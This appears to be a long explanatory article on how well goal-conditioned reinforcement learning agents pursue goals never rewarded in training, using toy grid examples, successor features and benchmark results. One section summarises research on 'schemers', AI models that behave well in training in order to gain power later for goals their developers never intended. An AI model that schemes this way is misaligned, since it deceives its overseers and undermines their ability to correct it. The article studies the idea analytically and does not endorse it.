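# Competence of goal-conditioned agents on goals never rewarded during training

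## What does it mean for an agent to pursue a goal it was never rewarded for?

A goal-conditioned agent is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a description of a goal as an input and acts to achieve that goal. The same network should behave differently when given a different description. Developers train the agent by rewarding it for success on a set of goals, but no set covers everything it will be asked to do. A household robot, for example, will eventually get a request it was never trained on, and engineers need to know how well it will respond. The question also matters in AI safety, where some researchers fear that a system could come to hold a goal its developers never intended, and want to know how skilfully it would pursue that goal. An agent's competence, meaning how well it pursues a goal, is distinct from which goal it pursues, and you can infer less about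 one from the other than you might expect.

### Reward, policy and value in a small room

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A toy example introduces most of its terms. An agent moves around a room of seven by seven tiles, each labelled (column, row). It starts in the bottom-left corner, on (1,1), and can step up, down, left or right. The tile it stands on is the state, s, and the step it takes is the action, a. After each step the environment returns a number called the reward, which is 1 if the agent arrives on the target tile, (5,1), and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run, which ends when the agent reaches the target or time runs out. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward.

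The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight along the bottom row arrives on its fourth step and earns 0.9³, about 0.73. An agent that takes six steps earns 0.9⁵, about 0.59. The value function V(s) is the return that a given policy can expect from state s onwards. For the straight walk, it rises from 0.73 on the starting tile through 0.81 and 0.9 to 1 on the tile next to the target, so the agent can find its way by stepping towards higher value. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a similar corridor to show why the discount matters. At γ = 0, only the final step has any value, so the agent ignores rewards more than one step away. At γ = 1, every route that reaches the target is worth the same, so the values don't favour shorter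 routes.

So far the target has been fixed in the reward, so the trained network will always head for (5,1). The goal-conditioned version adds the target, g, to the inputs. The policy becomes π(a|s,g), the value function becomes V(s,g), and the reward is 1 when the state matches g. At the start of each episode the trainer draws a goal, feeds it to the network and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) treats a goal as any yes-or-no test on states, so a goal can cover several tiles, such as "somewhere in column 3". A goal can also be a sentence, if the trainer can score how well a state matches the words.

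A goal-conditioned network accepts any pair of coordinates as a goal and produces some behavior in response, so we can measure its competence on new goals. We couldn't do this with six separate networks, each trained for one tile, because they have no way of accepting a seventh tile as a goal.

### Unseen, unrewarded and unachieved

Suppose the trainer assigns six goals: (2,1), (3,1) and (5,1) along the bottom row, and (1,2), (1,3) and (1,5) up the left-hand wall. The trainer never gives the network (4,1) as a goal, so the agent is never rewarded for reaching it. But the agent crosses (4,1) every time it takes the straight route to (5,1), so an unseen goal can be one that the agent has reached many times.

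The reverse can also happen, when the trainer adds (7,7), the far corner, to the list but the agent never gets there before time runs out. The network has then received the goal as an input thousands of times without any reward for reaching it. This problem is common in the field. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) describes rewards in goal-conditioned tasks as typically sparse, with the agent receiving one only when it reaches the goal. When goals are given in language, an instruction such as "Go to the tile above (1,4)" may be new to the network yet refer to (1,5), which was rewarded in training under another name.

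Whether (4,1) earned a reward depends on the learning algorithm, because many algorithms relabel past episodes with new goals and recompute the rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right, with movements that would have scored had the net stood further to the right. Their method, hindsight experience replay, stores each episode with the goal the trainer set, which *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls the original goal, and stores it again at least once with a goal the agent happened to reach. The simplest version uses the final state of the episode as the substitute goal, while the version that *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes samples the substitute from states reached later in the same episode. The algorithm then recomputes the reward as if the substitute had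 been the goal, and trains on the result. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the agent loses a point per step until the row matches a target pattern. A standard learner solved the puzzle for rows of up to 13 bits, and the same learner with relabelling solved it for rows of up to 50.

Because of relabelling, many casual claims that an agent "never trained" on a goal are false. In the room, an algorithm that draws substitute goals from anywhere along the path rewards the agent for reaching (4,1), although no human chose that tile. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, notes more generally that relabelling turns every final state in a stored dataset into a trained goal, and that broader versions do so for any state in it. The dataset may well be called "reward-free" because nobody labelled it, but training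 still rewards the agent for reaching thousands of goals.

*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) notes that an agent can only learn from relabelling about goals that lie on paths it actually took. Those paths cover a smaller share of the possible goals as the state space grows. The 50-bit puzzle has about 10¹⁵ patterns, far more than any training run could visit, so nearly every target the agent solved was one it had never reached or been rewarded for. Its skill did carry over to unrewarded goals, but those goals were built entirely from familiar parts.

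Shaped rewards and demonstrations need the same check. A shaped reward is given for getting closer to the target as well as for reaching it, so an agent can be rewarded for progress towards a tile it never reaches. Other agents are trained on demonstrations, with no reward at all. Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2019) trained the planner in *Regression Planning Networks* this way, so "never rewarded" would be true of all its goals and wouldn't distinguish one from another. A goal is therefore best called unrewarded only if achieving it never produced reward, or counted as a correct example, at any stage of training. A held-out goal, which the experimenters deliberately kept off the training list, may not meet that standard, so one has to check each experiment.

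### How far a goal lies from training

Unrewarded goals differ enormously in how much they require of the agent. We keep the six trained targets and assume that no relabelling has invalidated the test.

| Relation to the trained goals | Example in the room |
|---|---|
| Between them | Reach (4,1), which lies between (3,1) and (5,1) |
| Recombined from their parts | Reach (3,3): column 3 and row 3 both occur in training, never together |
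| Beyond their range | Reach (7,1), past every trained column |
| Opposed to one of them | Keep as far from (5,1) as the walls allow until time runs out |
| New in kind | Step on every tile exactly once |

The first three rows follow *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which calls them interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation. ("Zero-shot" means the agent gets no practice on the new case before the test.) In the survey's example, an agent trains sometimes with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and sometimes with gravity in that range while friction stays at 1. Testing it with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because it has seen those values only separately, while testing it with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation, because that value is outside the training range.

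Recombination can be hard for an agent even when it looks easy to a human. A network could handle all six trained tiles with the rule "if the target's column is above 1, walk right to it; otherwise walk up". Told to reach (3,3), an agent with that rule walks to (3,1) and stops, because training never penalised the shortcut. Kirk and colleagues observe that generalisation becomes much harder when training never varies two factors together, largely for this reason.

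Real tests often combine kinds of novelty that the table lists separately. Xu and colleagues define a goal as a conjunction of conditions, such as the pot being on the stove and the fridge being shut, and keep the training and test goals strictly disjoint. Their planner learns from demonstrations of two-dish meals with fewer than three ingredients, then faces a three-course meal with more ingredients. The test goal combines familiar conditions in a new way, but it also falls outside the training range because the meal is longer than any in training.

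An opposed goal, such as avoiding (5,1), is odd because it requires no new knowledge of the room. The agent already knows where (5,1) is, but its habit of walking there gets in the way. Training strengthened that habit in every episode with that target.

With goals that are new in kind, the more basic problem is how to communicate them to the agent. A pair of coordinates can't express "step on every tile exactly once", and the agent's current tile doesn't show whether it has done so. Murphy gives a less artificial example from the video game Minecraft, where a single moment of play may not show whether an agent has sheared a sheep to get wool; the researchers in that case scored a run of recent frames against the text of the goal. An agent can be given a new kind of goal only if its input can express one, whether in language or as a reward function supplied after training. Successor features,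 a technique for computing a policy's value under many different rewards, are used for the second approach.

The table is only a rough ranking of difficulty. If the trainer had assigned forty of the forty-nine tiles instead of six, the agent would probably have little trouble with (7,1) even if it was not on the list. The table also doesn't cover new surroundings, which Jeen distinguishes from new goals using the example of a smart thermostat. An agent trained to hold a building at 22°C faces a new task if someone asks for 18°C, and new dynamics if someone installs it in a different building. Benchmarks tend to mix the two. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 20 varied the reward, and all 20 varied something else as well. When an agent does poorly in one of those 20, the unfamiliar goal is therefore only one possible cause.

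### Measuring competence

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal within the time allowed. Where success comes in degrees, experimenters use the average return. Many papers also report the gap between the success rates on trained and held-out goals. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone. An agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly on both sets of goals, and the held-out goals may be harder or easier than the trained ones.

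A normalised score deals with the difference in difficulty. It places the agent on a scale that runs from random behaviour at 0 to a specialist, an agent trained directly on the test goal, at 1:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (specialist − random)

Suppose the agent reaches its trained tiles in 85% of episodes and the held-out tile (4,1) in 70%. A random walker reaches (4,1) in 10% of episodes and a specialist in 90%, so the agent's score is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. The agent reaches (7,1) in only 38% of episodes, but the floor there is slippery, and a random walker succeeds in 2% of episodes and a specialist in only 50%. The agent's score is therefore (38 − 2) / (50 − 2), which is also 0.75. Its success rate falls 15 points below the trained rate on (4,1) and 47 points below on (7,1), but its skill relative to what was possible is the same on both tiles.

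Subtracting the random score can change how competent an agent appears. Jeen reports that one family of methods reaches roughly 80% of the performance of agents trained to convergence on the task. If that figure is a plain ratio, its meaning depends on the task. Where random behaviour earns half of what the specialist earns, 80% of the specialist's score is a normalised score of 0.6. A badly trained specialist also inflates the normalised score of every agent compared with it.

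Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Suppose an agent told to reach (7,1) stops on (5,1) every time. It may be unable to cross the slippery tiles, or it may misread the input, treating column 7 as the largest column it knows. It may also ignore the goal input and go to (5,1) whatever it is told. This last case is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike training. All three cases produce a success rate of zero, though in the last one the agent's skill is not at fault. Changing the set-up can distinguish them. If the agent is placed on (7,1) and walks back to (5,1), it can cross the slippery tiles. If it is then told to reach (7,4), an agent that misreads large columns should head for (5,4), while one that ignores the input will go to (5,1) again.

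Jeen shows the same ambiguity in a working system. His agents infer the task from a handful of example states labelled with reward, then act on what they inferred. The agent misidentified the task when he fed noisy observations to the component that infers it, and misidentified its own situation when he fed them to the components that choose actions. Performance suffers in both cases, so we can't tell from the score alone which part failed.

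Even careful tests leave some doubt about which goal an agent is pursuing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the problem of distinguishing a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more specific version of it, such as winning by a certain margin. A player who always wins comfortably fits both descriptions. The problem affects methods that inspect a network's internal activations as much as those that observe its behaviour. It is less serious for measuring competence than it sounds, as long as evaluators score the agent against several candidate goals and acknowledge when its behaviour doesn't distinguish between them.

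### Why schemers raise the question

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training so that it can gain power later, for the sake of a goal its developers did not intend. His rough personal estimate was that a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model trained by the standard methods of the time would have about a 25% chance of behaving this way.

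Training rewards a schemer for the tasks its developers set. By hypothesis, it was never rewarded for achieving its own goal, and it probably never achieved that goal during training even by accident. Arguments about schemers nonetheless tend to assume that a schemer could use all the skill it acquired on the developers' tasks to pursue its hidden goal. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, a section of Carlsmith's report, makes this assumption explicit. It describes an argument on which a model has a "goal-slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", so that once scheming earns high reward, further training improves the engine and leaves the slot alone. Such an engine would serve whatever goal the slot contained. Carlsmith doubts that the separation is so neat, and *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* contrasts it with a picture in which goals, skills and habits are entangled. If they are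 entangled, a model might be much less competent at pursuing a goal that training never exercised than at pursuing the goals it was trained on.

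## Why would skill carry over to an unrewarded goal?

Skill can carry over to an unrewarded goal only if that goal has something in common with the goals the agent was trained on. A developer with unlimited computing power could avoid this requirement by listing every possible reward function, up to some precision, and training a policy for each. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that any practical method has to exploit relationships between tasks instead. For example, learning to get from a to c overlaps with learning to get from a to b and from b to c. Agents can exploit such relationships through smoothness in the goal input, linear structure in the reward, a compressed representation of where each policy leads, or planning with a world model. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions, so they fail on different goals.

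### Similar goals, similar values

The simplest mechanism needs only a single network that estimates the value V(s,g) of every state s for every goal g. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) credit this idea, called a universal value function, to Schaul and colleagues (2015). All goals share the same weights, so training on one goal also changes the estimates for the others. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input. If the true values also change gradually from goal to goal, the estimate for an untrained goal will be roughly right.

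In the seven-by-seven room with γ = 0.9, the starting tile has a value of 0.9 when the target is (3,1), two steps away, and 0.729 when the target is (5,1), four steps away. A network that interpolated linearly between these two trained values would give the starting tile 0.8145 for the unseen target (4,1), close to the correct value of 0.81. If the estimates for the other tiles are about as good, an agent that steps towards higher value will reach (4,1) without ever having earned a reward there.

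The estimate is only good if goals with similar representations in the network are also reached in similar ways. Two tiles separated by a thin wall have adjacent coordinates but may be twenty steps apart. Di Ventura and colleagues describe Hilbert representations, a method that addresses this by learning a map of the states on which distance corresponds to travel time. Smoothness also helps little with targets beyond the trained range, because there are no trained values on the far side to constrain the estimates. It can't rule out bad shortcuts either. The rule that sends an agent to (3,1) when the target is (3,3) is smooth in the target's row because it ignores the row.

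For goals that coordinates can't express, such as "keep away from (5,1)", functional reward encoding, another method in the survey, gives the network a sample of states labelled with their rewards, compressed into a short code. Its designers train it on a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards produced by random neural networks, hoping that later goals will resemble something in the mixture. But compression can give two reward functions the same code, and the network then behaves the same way for both, however much they differ.

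Even two goals with the same target tile can require different behaviour. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of reaching a goal: visiting it as much as possible, being there at one exact time, and arriving at least once within a time limit. The paper proves that the best policies under these definitions can differ in the same environment. In its example, an agent can cross a river by a jump that rarely succeeds or a bridge that takes longer, and the better choice depends on how the trainer scores arrival. Values learned under one definition may therefore lead to poor choices under another.

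### Rewards built from the same ingredients

Successor features rely on a stronger assumption than smoothness and get much more out of it. Suppose that on every step the agent records a list of numbers, φ, called features, such as whether it has just picked up a coin or a key. Suppose also that the reward for any goal of interest is a weighted sum of those features:

r = φ · w

The weights w describe the goal, and everything else about the environment stays the same from goal to goal. The value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π, written Q, is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Since w is the same on every step, it can come outside the sum:

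Q(s,a) = E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …] = ψ(s,a) · w

Here ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] is the policy's successor features, the expected discounted total of each feature. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues introduced them in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), building on Dayan's older method for predicting visits to individual states. Once an agent has learned ψ for a policy, it needs one multiplication per feature to calculate how well that policy would do on any new w.

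Agents learn ψ in the same way as they learn ordinary values, by making each estimate consistent with the estimate one step later:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ + γψ(s′,a′)]

In this update, each feature takes the place of the reward. An agent rewarded only for fetching keys can therefore learn how many coins it will pick up along the way, as long as someone has made coins one of its features.

So far this only evaluates old policies on a new goal. To act on the goal, the agent uses generalised policy improvement. In each state, it uses the successor features to compute the value of taking each available action and then following each of its trained policies. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of those policies. The resulting behaviour is at least as good on the new goal as the best trained policy, and can be better.

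### A coin, a key and a lamp

In a simple example, an agent starts on one of five tiles joined in a ring. In one direction, it meets a coin on its first step and a key on its second. In the other, it crosses two empty tiles and reaches the key on its third step without touching the coin. It can take each object once, and the episode ends when it takes the key. With a discount of 0.9, an object taken on step T counts for 0.9^(T − 1), as in the time-limit definition of Modirshanechi and colleagues.

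The developer trains one policy for "coin", w = (1, 0), and one for "key", w = (0, 1). Both go from the starting point towards the coin, the "key" policy because the short path earns 0.9 and the detour only 0.81. We then ask the agent to get the key and avoid the coin, w = (−1, 1), which it was never rewarded for doing. We can assume that the "coin" policy, once it has its coin, walks back and forth near the starting point and never takes the key.

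| First step | Policy followed afterwards | ψ (coin, key) | Value for "key, avoid coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the coin | "coin" | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Towards the coin | "key" | (1, 0.9) | −0.1 |
| Away from the coin | "coin" | (0.81, 0) | −0.81 |
| Away from the coin | "key" | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 |

The short path scores −0.1 at best and the detour 0.81, so the agent correctly takes the detour. Neither trained policy would have done this from the starting tile. The agent found the detour because it had learned to predict the result of first stepping the other way and then following the "key" policy. The minus sign caused no problem, even though training had strengthened a habit of walking to the coin. The agent chooses by comparing predictions, and it can use a prediction of where the coin will turn up just as well to avoid the coin as to reach it.

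There is a theorem on how badly this procedure can do. Barreto and colleagues proved an early version, and Di Ventura and colleagues give one with explicit constants. When the successor features are accurate and the reward is exactly linear in the features, it reduces to

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ‖φ‖ × (distance from w to the nearest trained w)

The loss is the largest shortfall from the best possible value, over all states and actions, and ‖φ‖ is the greatest length the feature vector can have. In the ring ‖φ‖ is 1, because the agent never takes two objects at once. The nearest trained goal is "key", at a distance of 1 from (−1, 1). The theorem therefore guarantees a loss of at most 2/0.1 × 1 × 1 = 20.

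The agent's actual loss on the ring is zero. Every return in this environment lies between −1 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 2, and a bound of 20 rules nothing out. It would rule something out only if some trained goal lay within 0.1 of the new one. The bound is loose partly because the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for the two goals to differ on every step forever, whereas the agent can take the coin only once. The bound does show that an agent with good features will lose little on goals very close to trained ones. It gives no reason to expect failure on goals further away.

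Suppose we now hang a lamp above the first empty tile on the detour without changing the features. The agent walks under the lamp every time it takes the detour, but it gets no guidance when we ask it to reach the lamp. Both features are zero at the lamp, and the new reward is zero wherever either feature is nonzero, so the weights that best fit the reward are (0, 0). Every row of the table then scores 0, and the agent reaches the lamp only if its way of breaking ties happens to lead there.

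Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, explains why this problem can't be fully eliminated. Any goal description with a limited number of entries must represent some different rewards identically. In the ring, "reach the lamp" and "keep away from the lamp" both become (0, 0), and "coin and lamp" becomes the same as "coin". Ollivier proves that the best an agent can do with a given description is to maximise the average of all the rewards that share it, weighted by how likely they are. In that average, the rewards for reaching the lamp and avoiding it cancel out. A schemer might be in the same position if its goal concerned something that its training never led it to represent.

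Training the features better doesn't necessarily solve this. Ollivier works out which features would give the best average performance over randomly drawn rewards, and they can be surprisingly narrow. One example is an agent with a single feature, patient enough that travel time hardly matters, in an environment where it can reach any state and stay there. For the broad class of Gaussian random rewards, the best feature reads the reward at just two states, and the agent goes to whichever is higher, ignoring the reward everywhere else. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of reward types to counteract this, but says it is unknown how much that would help.

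### Two features for a whole ring

The lamp makes it look as if an agent needs one feature for every thing it might be asked to reach. Touati and colleagues show that it can manage with far fewer. On a ring of n states, numbered 0 to n − 1, where the agent can step left or right, two features are enough to reach every state by the best route:

φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

If the weights are the features of the target state g, the reward at state s is φ(s) · φ(g), which equals cos(2π(s − g)/n). This reward peaks at the target and falls off equally on both sides, so an agent that maximises it takes the shorter way round to the target. The same construction works on a d-dimensional grid that wraps round at the edges, with one sine and one cosine for each dimension, so six features are enough for a three-dimensional grid of a million states.

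An agent trained on two or three targets on the ring could in principle learn features that serve all the others, even though nobody designed the features for those targets. The ring also shows that the mathematics can be too pessimistic. On a ring of twelve states, the reward we want is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, but the closest match that the two features allow reaches only 1/6 at the target. This is a very poor approximation of the reward, but it peaks at the target and rises toward it from every other state, so the agent still behaves perfectly.

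The choice of features matters more than how much information they carry. In the seven-by-seven room, the agent's column and row describe its position completely, but any weighted sum of the two is highest in a corner or along a wall, so no weights make (3,3) the best tile. Touati and colleagues had this problem in a maze with 20 target positions, where agents did badly using features from several standard techniques that learn to summarise the state. Their explanation is that position was already a good summary, so these techniques had nothing to add, but position is useless for this kind of transfer.

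### Forward-backward representations

Someone has to supply successor features with φ, or a separate training process has to find it. Forward-backward representations avoid this by learning directly where each policy leads. Let M(s,a,s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The value of the policy for any reward r is then the sum, over all states, of visits times reward:

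Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) r(s′)

In a large environment M is far too big to store, so the method approximates it as a product of two networks. The forward network F(s,a,z) summarises the future that follows an action, and the backward network B(s′) summarises what it takes to arrive at a state. The vector z is a code that selects one policy from a family, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from state s′:

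M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

The policy with code z always takes the action for which F(s,a,z) · z is highest. When a new reward arrives, the agent computes its code by averaging over states in the training data:

z_r = E[r(s)B(s)]

Substituting the product into the formula for Q gives Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r) · z_r, which is the quantity that the policy with code z_r maximises. The policy therefore chooses the best action according to its own values for the new reward, and any policy that does this in every state is optimal. To reach a particular state g, the agent uses z = B(g). It doesn't search over stored policies or plan. The method was the best of the eleven that Touati and colleagues tested.

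A goal given to such an agent may not be truly unrewarded. Training uses stored transitions with no task rewards attached, but it also draws codes z at random and improves the policy for each, and every code corresponds to some reward function. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call the method "pseudo reward-free". A test goal's code will almost never match one of the drawn codes exactly, but it may well lie among them, in which case the agent interpolates in the space of codes, much as a universal value function does between target tiles.

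In theory, forward-backward representations give the optimal policy for any reward, but only if the product reproduces M exactly, which would take infinitely many dimensions in a continuous environment. Touati and colleagues note that with d dimensions, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d outputs of B. They used 50 dimensions in most of their tests and 100 in the maze. The lamp is less of a problem here, because B would normally distinguish the lamp's tile from the others. The problem returns if we ask the agent to switch the lamp on and B's input contains only the agent's position. The method also can't help much with a goal that requires behaviour quite unlike anything in the stored data.

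### Where the errors come from

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the loss on a new goal into three parts, which the ring can illustrate. Inference error arises when the agent represents the environment adequately but its procedure for getting a policy from that representation is inadequate. Suppose the developer had trained only the "coin" policy and then asked for the key. A feature registers the key, but the "coin" policy never takes it whichever way the agent first steps, so both first steps score 0. Reward error arises when the features can't express the reward, as with the lamp. Approximation error comes from inaccurate estimates of ψ or its equivalent in other methods. In the ring, the right first step beats the wrong one by 0.91, so the estimates would have to be very inaccurate for the agent to go wrong, but the margin could be tiny in other environments.

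The full bound for successor features with generalised policy improvement has one term for each:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ‖φ‖ × (distance to the nearest trained w) + 2/(1 − γ) × (largest error in fitting r) + ‖w‖ × (largest error in ψ)

Some methods, such as universal successor features, remove an error term. They use a single network that takes w as input and estimates ψ for the best policy for that w. The agent no longer has to search a short list of old policies, so the inference error disappears. But the network must estimate ψ accurately for goals it never trained on, which again depends on smoothness.

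Di Ventura and colleagues measured this trade-off in Four Rooms, a grid world with 104 states and γ = 0.95, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. For the methods based on successor features, they divided the floor into blocks, with one feature per block, and gradually shrank the blocks. With large blocks, the features can't represent a preference for one tile over its neighbour, so reward error is high. It vanishes once every tile has its own feature. But the number of possible goals grows with the number of features, so a fixed set of trained policies covers them more thinly and inference error rises. Universal successor features had no inference error but considerably more approximation error. Forward-backward representations had no reward error, and as their dimension increased, their inference error fell while their approximation error grew. Total error was similar across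 the methods.

In another test, the researchers trained on only four goals and sorted 50 runs by the distance from the test goal to the nearest trained one. For successor features with policy improvement, that distance counts directly as inference error. For the other two methods, it adds to approximation error, because a network fits less well on rewards far from those it was trained on. So when a paper reports low error of one kind on unfamiliar goals, its method may just have more error of another kind. Four Rooms is a very simple environment, so I would not read much into the relative sizes of the errors there, but the trade-off between them follows from how the methods work.

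### Planning with a world model

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can plan for a new goal without a policy prepared in advance. It can simulate several courses of action, check each predicted outcome against the goal, take the first step of the best course, and then plan again from where it ends up. In the ring, a planner would simulate both directions, predict that one passes the coin, and take the other. It could also find the lamp if its predictions include the lamp. The planner only has to recognise success in a predicted outcome, so the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

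Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators as examples. Here it means an agent's internal means of predicting the results of its actions. Such a model may cover only what was useful in training, so the lamp could be missing from it too. Planning also takes computing time for every new goal, and small errors add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all fifty steps of a fifty-step prediction right only about 61% of the time.

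Many agents have no explicit world model, and researchers have long argued about whether a capable agent needs one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent must have learned one even if nobody built one in. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules don't change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

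The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery tile succeeds with an unknown probability P. We could offer the agent two goals and let it pursue either: succeed on at most k of the next n attempts, or succeed on more than k. A competent agent goes for the likelier one, and its first action shows which that is. As we raise k, the choice flips at around k = nP, which tells us P. Richens and colleagues show that an estimate P̂ obtained from the agent's choices satisfies

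|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101. Long goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, still yields an estimate within 0.07 of the true value if n is 1,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event. Richens and colleagues also prove that even perfect behaviour reveals nothing useful about the probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes.

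*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the original version as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at a rich set of goals and shows that a world model can be recovered from it. It doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan for any further goal, so it doesn't establish that a generally competent agent will be competent at a new one.

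An agent could, in principle, be just an enormous table that lists a good action for every situation and every goal of up to 100 subgoals. It would satisfy the theorem's conditions, so an engineer with access to the table could work out the environment's probabilities, add a planner and pursue goals of any length. But the agent itself would have no entry for a goal with 200 subgoals and no way of producing one. Neural networks are not tables, and Richens and colleagues cite evidence that some agents trained without an explicit model develop a form of internal planning. Still, only tests on new goals can establish whether a particular network can use what it has learned for a new purpose.

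## How well do agents reach new target states and maximise new rewards?

Researchers usually test agents on new rewards in simulated mazes and robots, where they can write a reward function quickly and train a specialist agent on it for comparison. In an early broad comparison of this kind, Touati and colleagues trained 11 methods on stored data without task rewards, then tested them on 13 tasks in four environments. One task was to reach 20 targets in a four-room maze. The other 12 were movement tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run and flip; a cheetah had to walk and run both forwards and backwards; and a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run and jump. All but one of the methods learned separately from three datasets, each collected by a different exploration algorithm, and the researchers repeated every combination with 10 random seeds. The agent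 received the target directly in the maze, but for the movement tasks it inferred what to do from 10,000 states labelled with their rewards.

Forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the score of a specialist trained on the same data with the task's rewards added, and 85% with the best dataset. These percentages don't subtract the score of random behaviour, so the normalised scores could be lower. Some of the tasks also didn't need a good goal representation. On the four-legged robot, agents whose features came from an untrained network scored 966 for standing with one dataset, while forward-backward agents scored 924. The agents with untrained features had still learned how to act, so 966 isn't the score of random behaviour, but it suggests that almost any features will do for standing.

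One of the three datasets was so unhelpful for the four-legged robot that even the specialist did poorly, which makes the agents compared with it look better than they are. The forward-backward agents' score for standing fell from 924 to 287 with that dataset, and Touati and colleagues note that one of the other methods looked artificially good.

The second-best method scored 74%. It used Laplacian features, which take similar values at states with frequent transitions between them in the data. Most of the others were inconsistent. One method, which learns similar features for states that occur close together in time, scored 736 in the maze with one dataset but only 12 and 19 with the other two. Another, which learns features that reveal which action the agent took, did very well on the cheetah with two datasets but badly on the four-legged robot with all three.

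It is debatable how many of these goals were truly unrewarded. The researchers drew about half of the practice codes at random and computed each of the others from the task of reaching a state picked at random from the data, so a maze target close to one of those states was almost a trained goal. Making the walker flip is a better test because the researchers didn't choose a practice code for it, although a random code might have come close.

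### When the agent misreads the reward

Researchers now often call such agents behavioural foundation models, meaning agents pretrained without task rewards that can act immediately on a reward function supplied later. The developer must first turn the reward into a code, usually by finding the feature weights that best fit the reward on average. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this step causes many of the failures. Most states in a typical dataset have low rewards, so the procedure can fit those states well but get the few high-reward states wrong.

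Suppose a target tile is worth 1 on every step the agent spends there, the eight tiles around it are muddy and worth −0.5, and all other tiles are worth 0. The agent has a single feature, φ, for closeness to the target, which is 1 on the target, 0.5 on the mud and 0 elsewhere. If the data contain each tile once, the weight that fits best is

w = Σφr / Σφ² = (1 − 8 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = −1/3

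A patient agent should cross the mud and stay on the target. But with a negative weight, being close to the target seems bad, so the agent keeps away. It has the skill to reach the target, since it would have gone there with any positive weight.

Tu and colleagues prove a bound that explains why an imperfect fit is sometimes harmless:

loss ≤ (difference in where the two policies go) × (largest error in the fitted reward)

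If the best policy for the fitted reward visits the same states as the best policy for the true reward, the loss is zero however badly the reward fits, as happened on the twelve-state ring.

The researchers can't calculate the first factor without knowing the best policy, so they use a substitute. Without retraining the network, they adjust the usual code to raise the fitted reward of high-reward states above that of the rest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. On nine tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation problems, this raised the success rate, averaged over five kinds of features, from 28.7% to 35.1%. Two other methods, which let the agent practise each task for 20 episodes with rewards, reached 20.8% and 27.7%, both below the usual code's 28.7%.

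In one maze, researchers varied the number of features in a Hilbert representation, a map on which distance stands for travel time. With 50 features, the agent succeeded in 74% of attempts with the usual code for the target and 88% with an adjusted one. With 500 features, the rates were 9% and 80%. The 500-feature agent could therefore reach most targets when given a better description of them, but testing it only with the usual code would have made it look nearly incompetent. These averages come from only three random seeds, but a difference of 71 points is hard to attribute to chance.

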